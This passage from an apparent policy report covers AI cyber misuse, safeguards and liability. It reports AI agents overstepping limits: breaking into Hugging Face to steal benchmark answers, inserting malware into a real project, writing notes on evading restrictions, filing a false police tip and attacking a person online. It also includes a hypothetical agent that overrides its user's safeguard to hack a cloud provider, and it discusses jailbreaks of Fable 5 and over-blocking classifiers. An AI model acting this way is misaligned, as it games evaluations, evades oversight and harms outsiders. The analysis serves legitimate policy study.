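Amazon called administration officials about Fable 5 two days after the model went on sale. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak that got past some of the model's safeguards, and that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

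On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to supply them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, including many of its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality at once, so it disabled the models for all customers.

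Accounts of the day often mention a 90-minute deadline. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat". A source familiar with Anthropic gave Fortune (2026) a similar account, but the two outlets may have spoken to the same person. An administration official instead described hours of unsuccessful talks early that Friday.

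Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* doesn't mention a deadline. It gives 5:21 p.m. as the time the written order arrived, and Axios reports that users lost access by about 10 p.m. If officials did set a 90-minute limit, it expired at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the written order arrived. The company may well have received such a demand by telephone, but it withdrew the models in response to the written order.

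The letter cited national security without naming a specific concern. Officials told reporters the reason was that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

Two weeks later, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported method, and promised the government earlier access to future models and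 faster warnings about jailbreaks.

### Whether the jailbreak justified a withdrawal

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same problems to weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore did not stop attackers from doing the same work with other models.

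Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had obtained help that defenders need every day. However, Anthropic had given her the report, and Amazon says it does not discuss its advice to governments, so the public has mostly heard one side's description of the evidence.

A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Officials also had reason to be cautious, because they were worried about the abilities behind the filters, and someone who has found one way through might find others. On 12 June they could not yet know how far the method would reach. That uncertainty might justify pausing access for a few days while experts tested the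 method, but it is a weak reason for barring every foreign user for more than two weeks.

Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry, because every known safeguard is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak. It distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class. Before the launch, outsiders in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours searching for a universal jailbreak without finding one, although AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic expects somebody to find one eventually.

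Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still need to do, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score very low for added ability. The developers would benefit from a lenient scale, so governments would need to test its scores independently.

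The new classifier blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests, which interrupts programmers more often during routine coding and debugging. As far as the published evidence shows, the jailbreak that prompted this change gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training rewards a model for declining harmful requests and helping with acceptable ones. Because the resulting behaviour is part of the model, it applies wherever the model runs, unless someone retrains it. A trained model can also offer a safer alternative to what the user requested. When OpenAI asked its standard GPT-5.5 for a working exploit of a published vulnerability, one possible response was to decline and offer a program that checks whether a system uses the affected version.

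Training models to refuse harmful requests has become more effective. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one in twelve requests still got through, OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring, and later investigates suspicious accounts.

Better training can't supply facts that the model lacks, such as whether someone who asks it to test a server has the owner's permission.

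### Classifiers and their safety margin

A classifier can apply different limits to the same model. Fable 5's classifiers examine requests and answers, and when they detect a possible cyber risk, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers in Fable's place. The user sees a notice. Anthropic can change a classifier without retraining the main model, as it did in June, and can lift it for particular users, which is how one model can serve as both Fable and Mythos. (Anthropic and AISI had also switched classifiers off in the tests that led to the malicious package and the invented reviewer.)

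Fable's classifiers block plainly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits to break into a particular company, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities in a program. They also block many requests that are probably harmless, because a classifier that stops only obvious attacks will miss some disguised ones. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

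A wide margin catches more of the harmful requests near the boundary, and someone who gets past its outer edge may still get only harmless help. Anthropic places Amazon's jailbreak in this margin. The disadvantage is that almost everything in the margin is legitimate work.

At the launch, Anthropic said that its filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions. An executive admitted to Fortune (2026) that the filters would block some harmless requests at first. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose business routes requests to different models, said that his customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic acknowledged in the model's safety documentation that its filters were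 still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier gives mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. In a hypothetical example, people run 10 million coding sessions, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| Type of session | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
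| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 50,000 |
| All | 10,000,000 | about 50,095 |

Only about one flagged session in 527 is harmful, and the classifier misses five harmful sessions. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 105,000, but it flags one in 200. The detector of social media swarms in the earlier example did better. About one in twelve of its alarms was correct, because swarm accounts made up a much larger share of all accounts than harmful sessions do of all sessions.

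The harm from false alarms depends on how the company responds. If employees spent five minutes reviewing each alarm, they would need almost 4,200 hours to find 95 attackers. Banning every flagged user would punish tens of thousands of innocent people. Passing the request to a weaker model does far less harm, which helps explain why Anthropic chose that response for Fable 5 and could accept a wide margin.

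Agents make the problem worse because their sessions are long. If a classifier checks each step and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless steps, it will interrupt about 10% of harmless tasks that take 1,000 steps, assuming its errors are independent. A person who is watching can restart the task, but an agent working overnight may stop. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to security.

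A company can improve these odds by learning more about its users. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. Suppose 50 of the 100 harmful sessions come from risky accounts with 10,000 sessions in total. The same classifier would give about 48 correct alarms and 50 false ones for those accounts. But looking for risky accounts can be unfair if the company's signs of risk also fit ordinary security researchers.

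Anthropic also requires business customers to let it keep data from their use of these models for 30 days, so that it can look for attacks spread across many requests. This improves detection but reduces privacy for customers who send confidential code. In September, Anthropic introduced safeguards for business users that it considers as protective as keeping no data, while still letting it look for misuse.

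### Access for vetted users

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme changes what a model will do according to who is using it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a published vulnerability. The standard GPT-5.5 would not write an exploit for it. The version for vetted defenders wrote one for checking their own repairs, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, prepared the live test. OpenAI trained that model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

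The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels above standard access, which OpenAI describes on its help pages.

| Access | Who can get it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Code review, repairs and other general security work |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved people and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, for defensive work such as analysing malware |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Specialised models, and fewer refusals on others, for authorised break-in tests and exploit writing |

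An individual who applies for Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, verify their identity and secure the account with a physical key. The key makes it harder for a criminal to take over a trusted account. Users must also turn Daybreak on for the work that needs it, and they may not share their access with customers.

Vetting users suits security work better than a single rule for everyone, because it gives OpenAI evidence about the user that a request can't provide. Vetting doesn't show that the user has permission to test a particular target, so OpenAI still depends on users' honesty and its own monitoring.

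Vetting requirements are most likely to hurt people without an employer or a reputation. Sinan Can Demir, the student who discovered the malware in myNetwork, asked an ordinary Claude chatbot to check his finding. OpenAI lists malware analysis among the uses for Blue. If every chatbot required a vetted account to discuss suspicious code, Demir would have had to apply for one before getting a second opinion, while the agent kept telling the maintainer that the code was safe.

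Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program places fewer restrictions on vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos access. In April, only a small, chosen group could use such a model.

### Giving people repairs without the model

In August, Anthropic began offering the results of Mythos 5's work to people who could not use the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains how this works in Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for business customers. A customer chooses a collection of its own code, which Mythos 5 scans in the background. The model returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, and a person must approve every repair. The customer cannot type a new instruction asking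 Mythos 5 to attack something.

A company can build a tool that scans code and returns only repairs. This filters the form of the answer, which is easier to control than the purpose of a request, since a company can't build a tool that returns exploits only to honest people. The list of flaws would still be valuable to an attacker, so the company has to limit whose code the tool scans. The tool also can't replace open-ended research, in which a defender often doesn't know in advance what to ask for.

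### The defensive work at stake

The tasks that help attackers overlap most with those that help defenders when someone tries to prove that software is safe. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. People can confirm such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it by using a proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step.

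To prove that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, Claude has to consider every permitted input and show that none causes the error. If one does, the proof fails, and that input may point to a vulnerability. Claude found bugs during the project and fixed some before it could finish the proofs. A classifier that blocked every search for dangerous inputs would also block this work, which protects a library's users against a whole class of attacks.

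Some of the proofs cover only test programs and inputs up to a set size. But this kind of work used to take people years. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years, so most volunteer projects could never have considered such work. Anthropic could run the project with its own model and staff, but a maintainer who tried the same thing through Fable 5 might have triggered the filters repeatedly.

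Anthropic has also set up a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software. The credits pay for AI, but curl's maintainers lacked the time to review what AI had already found, so the fund will help more if it produces tested repairs than if it produces more reports.

### How long a restriction can last

Developers can filter requests only to models they run themselves. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 6-7 months in cyber capabilities. By that estimate, the best open-weight models on that date were roughly level with the closed models of mid-March to mid-April, the period in which Anthropic announced Mythos Preview (7 April).

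This gives a rough sense of how long a restricted release can keep similar abilities from attackers. After about half a year, an attacker may be able to download an open-weight model with similar abilities and run it with no classifier, no identity check and no record held by a developer. The gap on a particular task may differ from the gap measured across tests, so this doesn't prove that any open-weight model could do everything Mythos Preview could.

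Six months is long enough to repair many flaws in a browser that updates itself, but short for hospital equipment or factory controls, which may run the same software for years. The delay also helps only if someone uses it to make repairs, and the people who need it most may not have early access. If Glasswing's members had repaired only their own products, the delay would have done little for a small company that writes its own software.

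A shorter delay could still be useful, and a closed model may remain easier to use or better at long attacks even after other models match its test scores. But permanently filtering an ability that is freely available elsewhere mostly affects law-abiding users. The safety margin needs to shrink as open-weight models improve, or it will keep blocking defenders after it no longer slows attackers.

### Export controls on intrusion software

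Governments had already struggled to separate attackers' tools from defenders' tools. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty countries coordinate their export controls, added rules on "intrusion software". It defined this as software designed to evade a computer's monitoring or defeat its protections in order to take data or run an outsider's instructions. The rules controlled products specially designed to create, deliver or direct such software, and technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

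A main aim was to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. But security researchers also write exploits to show that a flaw is real, and send them across borders to the people who can fix it. When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version in 2015, researchers and companies objected that they might need a licence to report a vulnerability to a foreign colleague, and the department abandoned that version. In December 2017, the Wassenaar countries agreed to exempt technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. Moussouris, who later criticised the order against Anthropic, advised the US delegation in the negotiations.

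The revision that protected defenders' everyday work took four years. The June 2026 order repeated the original mistake more broadly, because it covered every foreign user of two models, whatever they were doing. Its list of approved organisations came two weeks later.

Wassenaar's definition would not easily fit these models either, because it depends on a product's intended purpose, and a general coding model has no single purpose. A model like GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be permissive with security tasks, comes closer. Wassenaar also exempts software in the public domain, so its rules were never a way to recall hacking tools that anyone could already download.

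### When US courts treated code as speech

In the United States, a general restriction on writing or publishing code would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power over speech. In the 1990s, the government required a licence to export encryption software and counted posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it.

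In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges ruled the licensing system unconstitutional because it required permission before publication, gave officials too much discretion and lacked adequate safeguards. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they reached a decision. *Junger v. Daley* (2000), from another appeal court, remains a clearer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on a website, and the judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

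The judges in *Junger* recognised that code also makes computers do things, and that the government may sometimes regulate this function even though code is protected as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeal court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order that kept a hacker magazine from posting it because the order targeted what the program did.

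The First Amendment restrains the government, so Anthropic can filter its own model without raising this issue, though a law requiring the filter might raise it. None of the three cases involved a model that writes code on request, and they don't settle whether the June order was lawful. But they suggest that a law against using exploits on other people's systems would be easier to defend than one requiring a licence to write or publish code. Lutnick's power to change the list of approved users at any time resembles the discretion that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*.

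### What developers can restrict

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three stages: someone gains an ability, uses it to cause harm, and faces the consequences. They generally prefer measures at the later stages because these interfere less with legitimate use. They think limiting the ability itself makes most sense when the harm would be severe, other measures would not be enough, and the limit can be narrow.

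Writing new exploits for well-protected systems meets these conditions fairly well. One exploit for a popular browser could affect millions of people before the browser's maker releases a fix. Few customers need to write one, and a company can ask those who do to prove who they are. Running an exploit against a live system is an even narrower category, so it is better suited to a strict limit.

Code writing in general does not meet the conditions. Most programs are harmless, other people can test or reject a harmful one, and a limit on all code could not be narrow. These filters suit publishing even less. Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh and the false tip to the Philadelphia police contained nothing useful to an intruder, so a classifier built to detect hacking would not be expected to stop them.

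OpenAI's current rules show how a narrow restriction can change with time. Members of Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals on older models such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but face the standard limits on GPT-6.2 Astra. In September OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, and then Blue users. According to its help pages, those abilities are still reserved for Red.

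## Who is liable and who must report when an agent causes harm

When filters and access rules fail, the people harmed need someone to hold responsible. Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI agent, because it is not a legal person, so courts have to look for a person or company behind it. Many laws depend on what someone knew or intended, but in most of the 2026 incidents, neither the developer nor the operator intended what the agent did.

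### Hacking laws and intent

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and took data. According to *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI had set the agents a test that asked for working attacks on hundreds of real software flaws. The agents concluded that Hugging Face probably held the answers and broke in to steal them. The firm thinks the CFAA would probably cover a person who did the same. But OpenAI had asked only for a high score and had tried to keep the agents off the internet.

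Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest a way around this problem. One clause of the CFAA covers a person who accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that it could be reckless to run a hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the outside world. However, the clause also requires the access to be intentional, so a prosecutor would have to show that somebody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter other people's computers.

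The defendants in the two cited precedents had deliberately sent software to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents. This difference weakens both precedents. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeal court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a judge accepted that car owners had adequately alleged intent when a remote software update caused unplanned damage.

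Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he says a company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. In June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

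British law has a similar gap. Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* covers a person who makes a computer do something "with intent to secure access" to a program or data. AISI gave its agent internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards, and the agent then tried to slip malware into a real project. Section 1 would be hard to apply, however careless these arrangements were, because AISI intended an attack on a simulated network.

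Mishcon de Reya asks whether releasing such a system recklessly or negligently should be an offence. A new offence could fill the gap, but legislators would have to word it carefully, because a broad one could discourage useful security tests. The firm also warns that hacking laws may not distinguish between defensive and offensive intrusion.

### When an agent acts for a customer

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself as AI. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains why a federal appeal court sided with Perplexity on 4 August. The offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) apply to "whoever" accesses a computer. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, not a software tool, and held that the customer had accessed Amazon with the agent's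 help.

How the agent worked mattered to this decision. It took screenshots on the customer's computer and sent them to Perplexity, which returned instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The judges left open whether a developer would be responsible for a more autonomous agent, or for one that contacted a website directly. They also ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win under the hacking laws, so Amazon can still argue that Perplexity broke its terms of service.

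The ruling gives developers some protection, but it could leave a victim with nobody to sue under the CFAA. In the Australian gym case, an agent whose user wanted a class cancelled a stranger's place on a waiting list. If a US court treated the user as the person who accessed the booking site, the user could argue that they never asked for the cancellation, and the developer could argue that it never accessed the site.

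OpenAI would find it harder to use Perplexity's defence for the Hugging Face attack, because it both trained the models and ran the test, so there was no customer to hold responsible. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI over that attack under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

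A civil claim like Amazon's also requires at least $5,000 in losses within a year. A company could easily lose that much investigating a break-in, but the volunteer who spent hours cleaning up the German wiki might have trouble showing a loss that large.

### False statements that nobody meant to make

Laws on defamation and false reports can also raise the question of whose knowledge counts, which a Singapore court considered for ordinary trading software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a glitch at a cryptocurrency exchange, a company's program sold currency at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange argued that the trades were a mistake and that the seller must have known it. Since no person had made the trades, the court asked what the seller's programmer had known when writing the program. The programmer had not known of any mistake, so the court let the trades stand.

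IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), which records the discussions of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, gives reasons to doubt that this test would work for AI agents. The *Quoine* program followed fixed rules, but an agent can do things its programmer never considered. A company could then avoid responsibility because its agent was unpredictable. One judge in *Quoine* preferred to ask whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the result as an error. Courts would then not need to establish what the programmer was thinking, but businesses would find it harder to predict which contracts a court would enforce.

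The false tip to the Philadelphia police illustrates the problem with any offence that requires a person to know that a report is false. Nobody at Anthropic knew the tip was false when the police website received it, because the company found the tip only later.

Rathbun's operator is in a weaker position, because they left the attack on Shambaugh online after hearing about the angry reaction. A claim that depends on what the operator knew would be easier to make about the days that followed than about the moment of publication. IMDA's working group thought that courts could focus on the person whose instructions an agent followed, rather than on the agent. Rathbun's operator had told the agent to have strong opinions and not to back down, but had not told it to accuse anyone of prejudice, so a court would have to decide how much of the attack those instructions covered.

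California's Assembly Bill 316 prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the system itself. The company can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that someone else shares responsibility. If a claim requires intent, the plaintiff must still prove it.

### Negligence

Negligence requires no intent, so it fits these cases better. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than the law expects, and caused a reasonably foreseeable loss.

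IMDA's working group tested these rules on a hypothetical case. Alice uses a company's agent as a personal assistant and tells it to ask her before it does anything drastic. She wants a place in a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. The agent needs her details from an online document, but the cloud provider is down for maintenance. In its written reasoning, the agent notes that it would normally consult Alice, but that she is asleep and the class may fill up. It hacks the provider, causes further downtime and accidentally publishes strangers' documents, some of which criminals use for identity theft.

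The strangers would have trouble showing that Alice or the agent's maker owed them a duty, since neither had a relationship with them. They would also have trouble showing that anyone was careless, because Alice had written a sensible safeguard, the maker had warned that agents can behave unexpectedly, and the cloud provider had ordinary security. The agent's reasoning suggests that it ignored Alice's safeguard, but such text does not always reflect how a model reached a decision. The maker's terms might shift the loss to Alice, but they could not bind strangers who had never agreed to them.

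Whether the loss was foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes it. Courts generally ask whether someone could have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact way it happened. A company whose trading agent steals from other accounts might not have foreseen the theft, but it could have foreseen that bad trades would lose money. Some members of the working group thought hacking was too far removed from booking a class to be foreseeable. Others replied that everyone already knows agents are unpredictable, so anyone who gives an agent more freedom accepts the risk.

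A negligence claim would be stronger in some of the real incidents than in others. Anthropic and its testing partner left an environment connected to the internet when either could have checked it. OpenAI's agents got out through a vulnerability nobody had known about, and UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent if the flaw was not reasonably evident. But OpenAI seems to have had warnings. In a joint letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general cite reports that an agent had left notes on how to get around the company's restrictions, and that earlier tests had involved disconnected monitoring systems.

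The disclosures have also made later accidents easier to foresee. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and AISI's agent began its most serious attack on 25 July or soon after, so AISI could hardly argue that nobody had imagined a test agent attacking outsiders. But negligence law compensates people for losses, and AISI found no evidence of harm. The false tip also seems to have caused little damage. Shambaugh was harmed, but could recover damages in negligence only if a court accepted that negligence covers injury to reputation.

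Proof is another obstacle. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, points out that in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the company that caused the harm held the main records and examined them only after an outside event. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without studying its software. The same reasoning could work for an agent that breaks into a company, but it would help less if an agent put false information in a form it was allowed to send.

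Official guidance may help courts decide how much care to expect. IMDA's working group lists measures according to what each party controls. The model's developer could train the model to follow instructions and could disclose where it fails to do so. The company that builds the agent could test it for illegal actions and add approval steps. The user could monitor the agent, although the working group doubts that an ordinary person should have to watch a general-purpose agent constantly. The group refers readers to publications such as the Australian Signals Directorate's advice on adopting agents for technical detail. NIST's 2026 document on agent security is a request for information, so it doesn't set a standard for companies.

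### The EU's new product liability rules

A new EU Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A consumer who sues under it does not have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused damage. If the claim is plausible, the maker must disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, a court can presume what the consumer would otherwise have to prove.

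These rules would help with the problem Lowenstein Sandler describes, but they would not cover any of the 2026 incidents, because the models involved came into use too early. UK Human Rights Blog adds that the directive protects only consumers, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. The European Commission had proposed easing the burden of proof for AI harm more generally, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

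A defect could also be hard to prove. An agent that hacks a cloud provider to book a class has plainly malfunctioned, but one instructed to hold strong opinions may be working as intended when it writes a hostile blog post, even if its maker never wanted it to attack a private person.

Britain's equivalent law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, does not treat software as a product. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act and may consider whether to change this.

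### What a reporting duty would have caught

Someone can sue only after learning what happened. The security companies that installed Claude's package from PyPI, for example, had no contract requiring Anthropic to warn them. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all deal with reporting by AI developers. The cases such a law covers depend mainly on how it defines an incident. The table applies three hypothetical definitions to the 2026 cases.

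| Incident | Death, injury or major financial damage | Unauthorised access to someone else's computer | Any unplanned action that affects outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious package on PyPI | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious code offered to myNetwork | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Messages on the German wiki | No | Disputed | Yes |
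| False tip to the Philadelphia police | No | No | Yes |
| Blog attack on Shambaugh | No | No | Yes |

The narrowest definition of a reportable incident would exclude almost every case, while the broadest would require a report for every stray comment an agent leaves on a website. A sensible compromise would be to tell regulators about serious cases and the people affected about every case.

A reporting duty on developers would probably not have exposed the agent Rathbun, because its operator kept switching between providers. The report would have had to come from the operator.

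A reporting deadline also needs a starting point. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and 11 more to disclose it. A deadline that began on discovery would have covered only those 11 days, and a company that never checked its records would never have to report. By contrast, Pinsent Masons reports that AISI briefed authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, on the day it discovered its agent's attacks.

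It may also be unclear when a company has discovered something. US Representative Casar (2026) wrote in a September letter that OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team saw its models communicating without authorisation as early as late May but did not escalate the matter. A reporting law would have to specify whether one team's knowledge counts as the company's.

Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act may not have required OpenAI's report to the European Commission about the wiki. The deadlines in the EU's code for general-purpose models don't cover it either. OpenAI may therefore have reported more than it had to and still not have told the people who ran the wiki.

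### What the authorities did

On 3 August, the 15 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. They also demanded that it stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show it can do so safely, and that it protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful activity. They mentioned consumer-protection and data-privacy laws that OpenAI may have broken, but did not specify a violation. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August.

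In a letter that the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published on 10 August, 22 members of Congress asked Anthropic to release its logs and answer 17 detailed questions. They asked whether the company had checked its testing partner's environment, how often its models had left their permitted environments in the past year, and how close Claude had come to obtaining real money. They also questioned Anthropic's claim that the models had believed the internet was simulated, because the company's own research had found that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced it.

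Anthropic replied on 24 August. Casar called the reply insufficient, said it did not fully answer most of the questions, and set a new deadline of 15 September. He noted that the reply gave no indication that Anthropic would have found the incidents without OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's September assessment answered one of the objections by reporting experiments that tested the models' supposed beliefs. The results supported the members' doubts.

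In October, the Commission's AI Office formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Bot Mutiny cites a Euronews report that the office had found their voluntary disclosures inadequate. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

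The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research and testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped during development. A Commission official replied that the law becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

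The Commission's argument fits the Hugging Face attack best, because OpenAI's agents escaped and the attack affected customers in the EU. It is less convincing for Anthropic's models, whose environment was already connected to the internet. It also doesn't fit the wiki case well, because OpenAI had let those agents browse the web, and a hobby site that hardly anyone used is a small part of the EU market. Even so, The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that the Commission was looking into the wiki case in September. Stanciuc reports another possible argument, that the incidents revealed a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument would not depend on an escape, but the exemption would still be an obstacle.

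### Whether existing law is enough

Most of IMDA's working group thought judges could handle many cases by adapting contract and negligence law. According to UK Human Rights Blog, most of the reported incidents could probably support a negligence claim. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper argues in *AI liability enters the real world* that the question will usually be which company in the chain is liable, rather than whether anyone is. Calo expects negligence law to encourage better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

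These arguments are fairly convincing for a company that suffers a costly break-in and can afford lawyers and experts, but less so for a volunteer who loses an afternoon or someone whose attacker is anonymous. Existing law is also unclear when everyone took reasonable care. Herbosch (2025) observes in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI decisions are as imperfect as human ones, so wider use will inevitably cause some harm. Under negligence law, the victim of a blameless accident usually bears the loss.

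### Strict liability

Strict liability would make a company pay for harm its agent causes even if nobody was careless. Lawyers often compare escaped agents to the water in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case. A mill owner built a reservoir over old mine shafts, not knowing they led to a neighbour's mine, and the water flooded the mine. The courts made the mill owner pay because someone who keeps a dangerous thing on their land does so at their own risk. Later judges narrowed the rule to harm of a foreseeable type.

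The main objection to liability without fault is that an agent's effects can spread much further than a flood's, so a company might owe money to people it had never heard of, and small firms might stop offering agents. IMDA's working group also worried that users would take less care if somebody else always paid, and that careful developers would owe as much as careless ones. Supporters reply that even a careful developer knows its agent is unpredictable and chooses to sell it anyway. They would rather have the companies argue among themselves over who pays than make the victim sort it out.

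Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see AI as socially useful, so legislators would probably have to. They could limit strict liability to dangerous uses, cap damages, or cover only people the agent harmed directly. Under that last limit, the cloud provider in Alice's case could claim damages, but the strangers whose documents leaked might not be able to.

Hacking tests run with the safeguards off would be a good first target for a strict rule, because few organisations run them, the danger is obvious, and a tester can prevent most of the harm by blocking network access. A strict rule for every agent that writes code or publishes text would be much harder to justify, because most of that activity is harmless.

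### Registering operators

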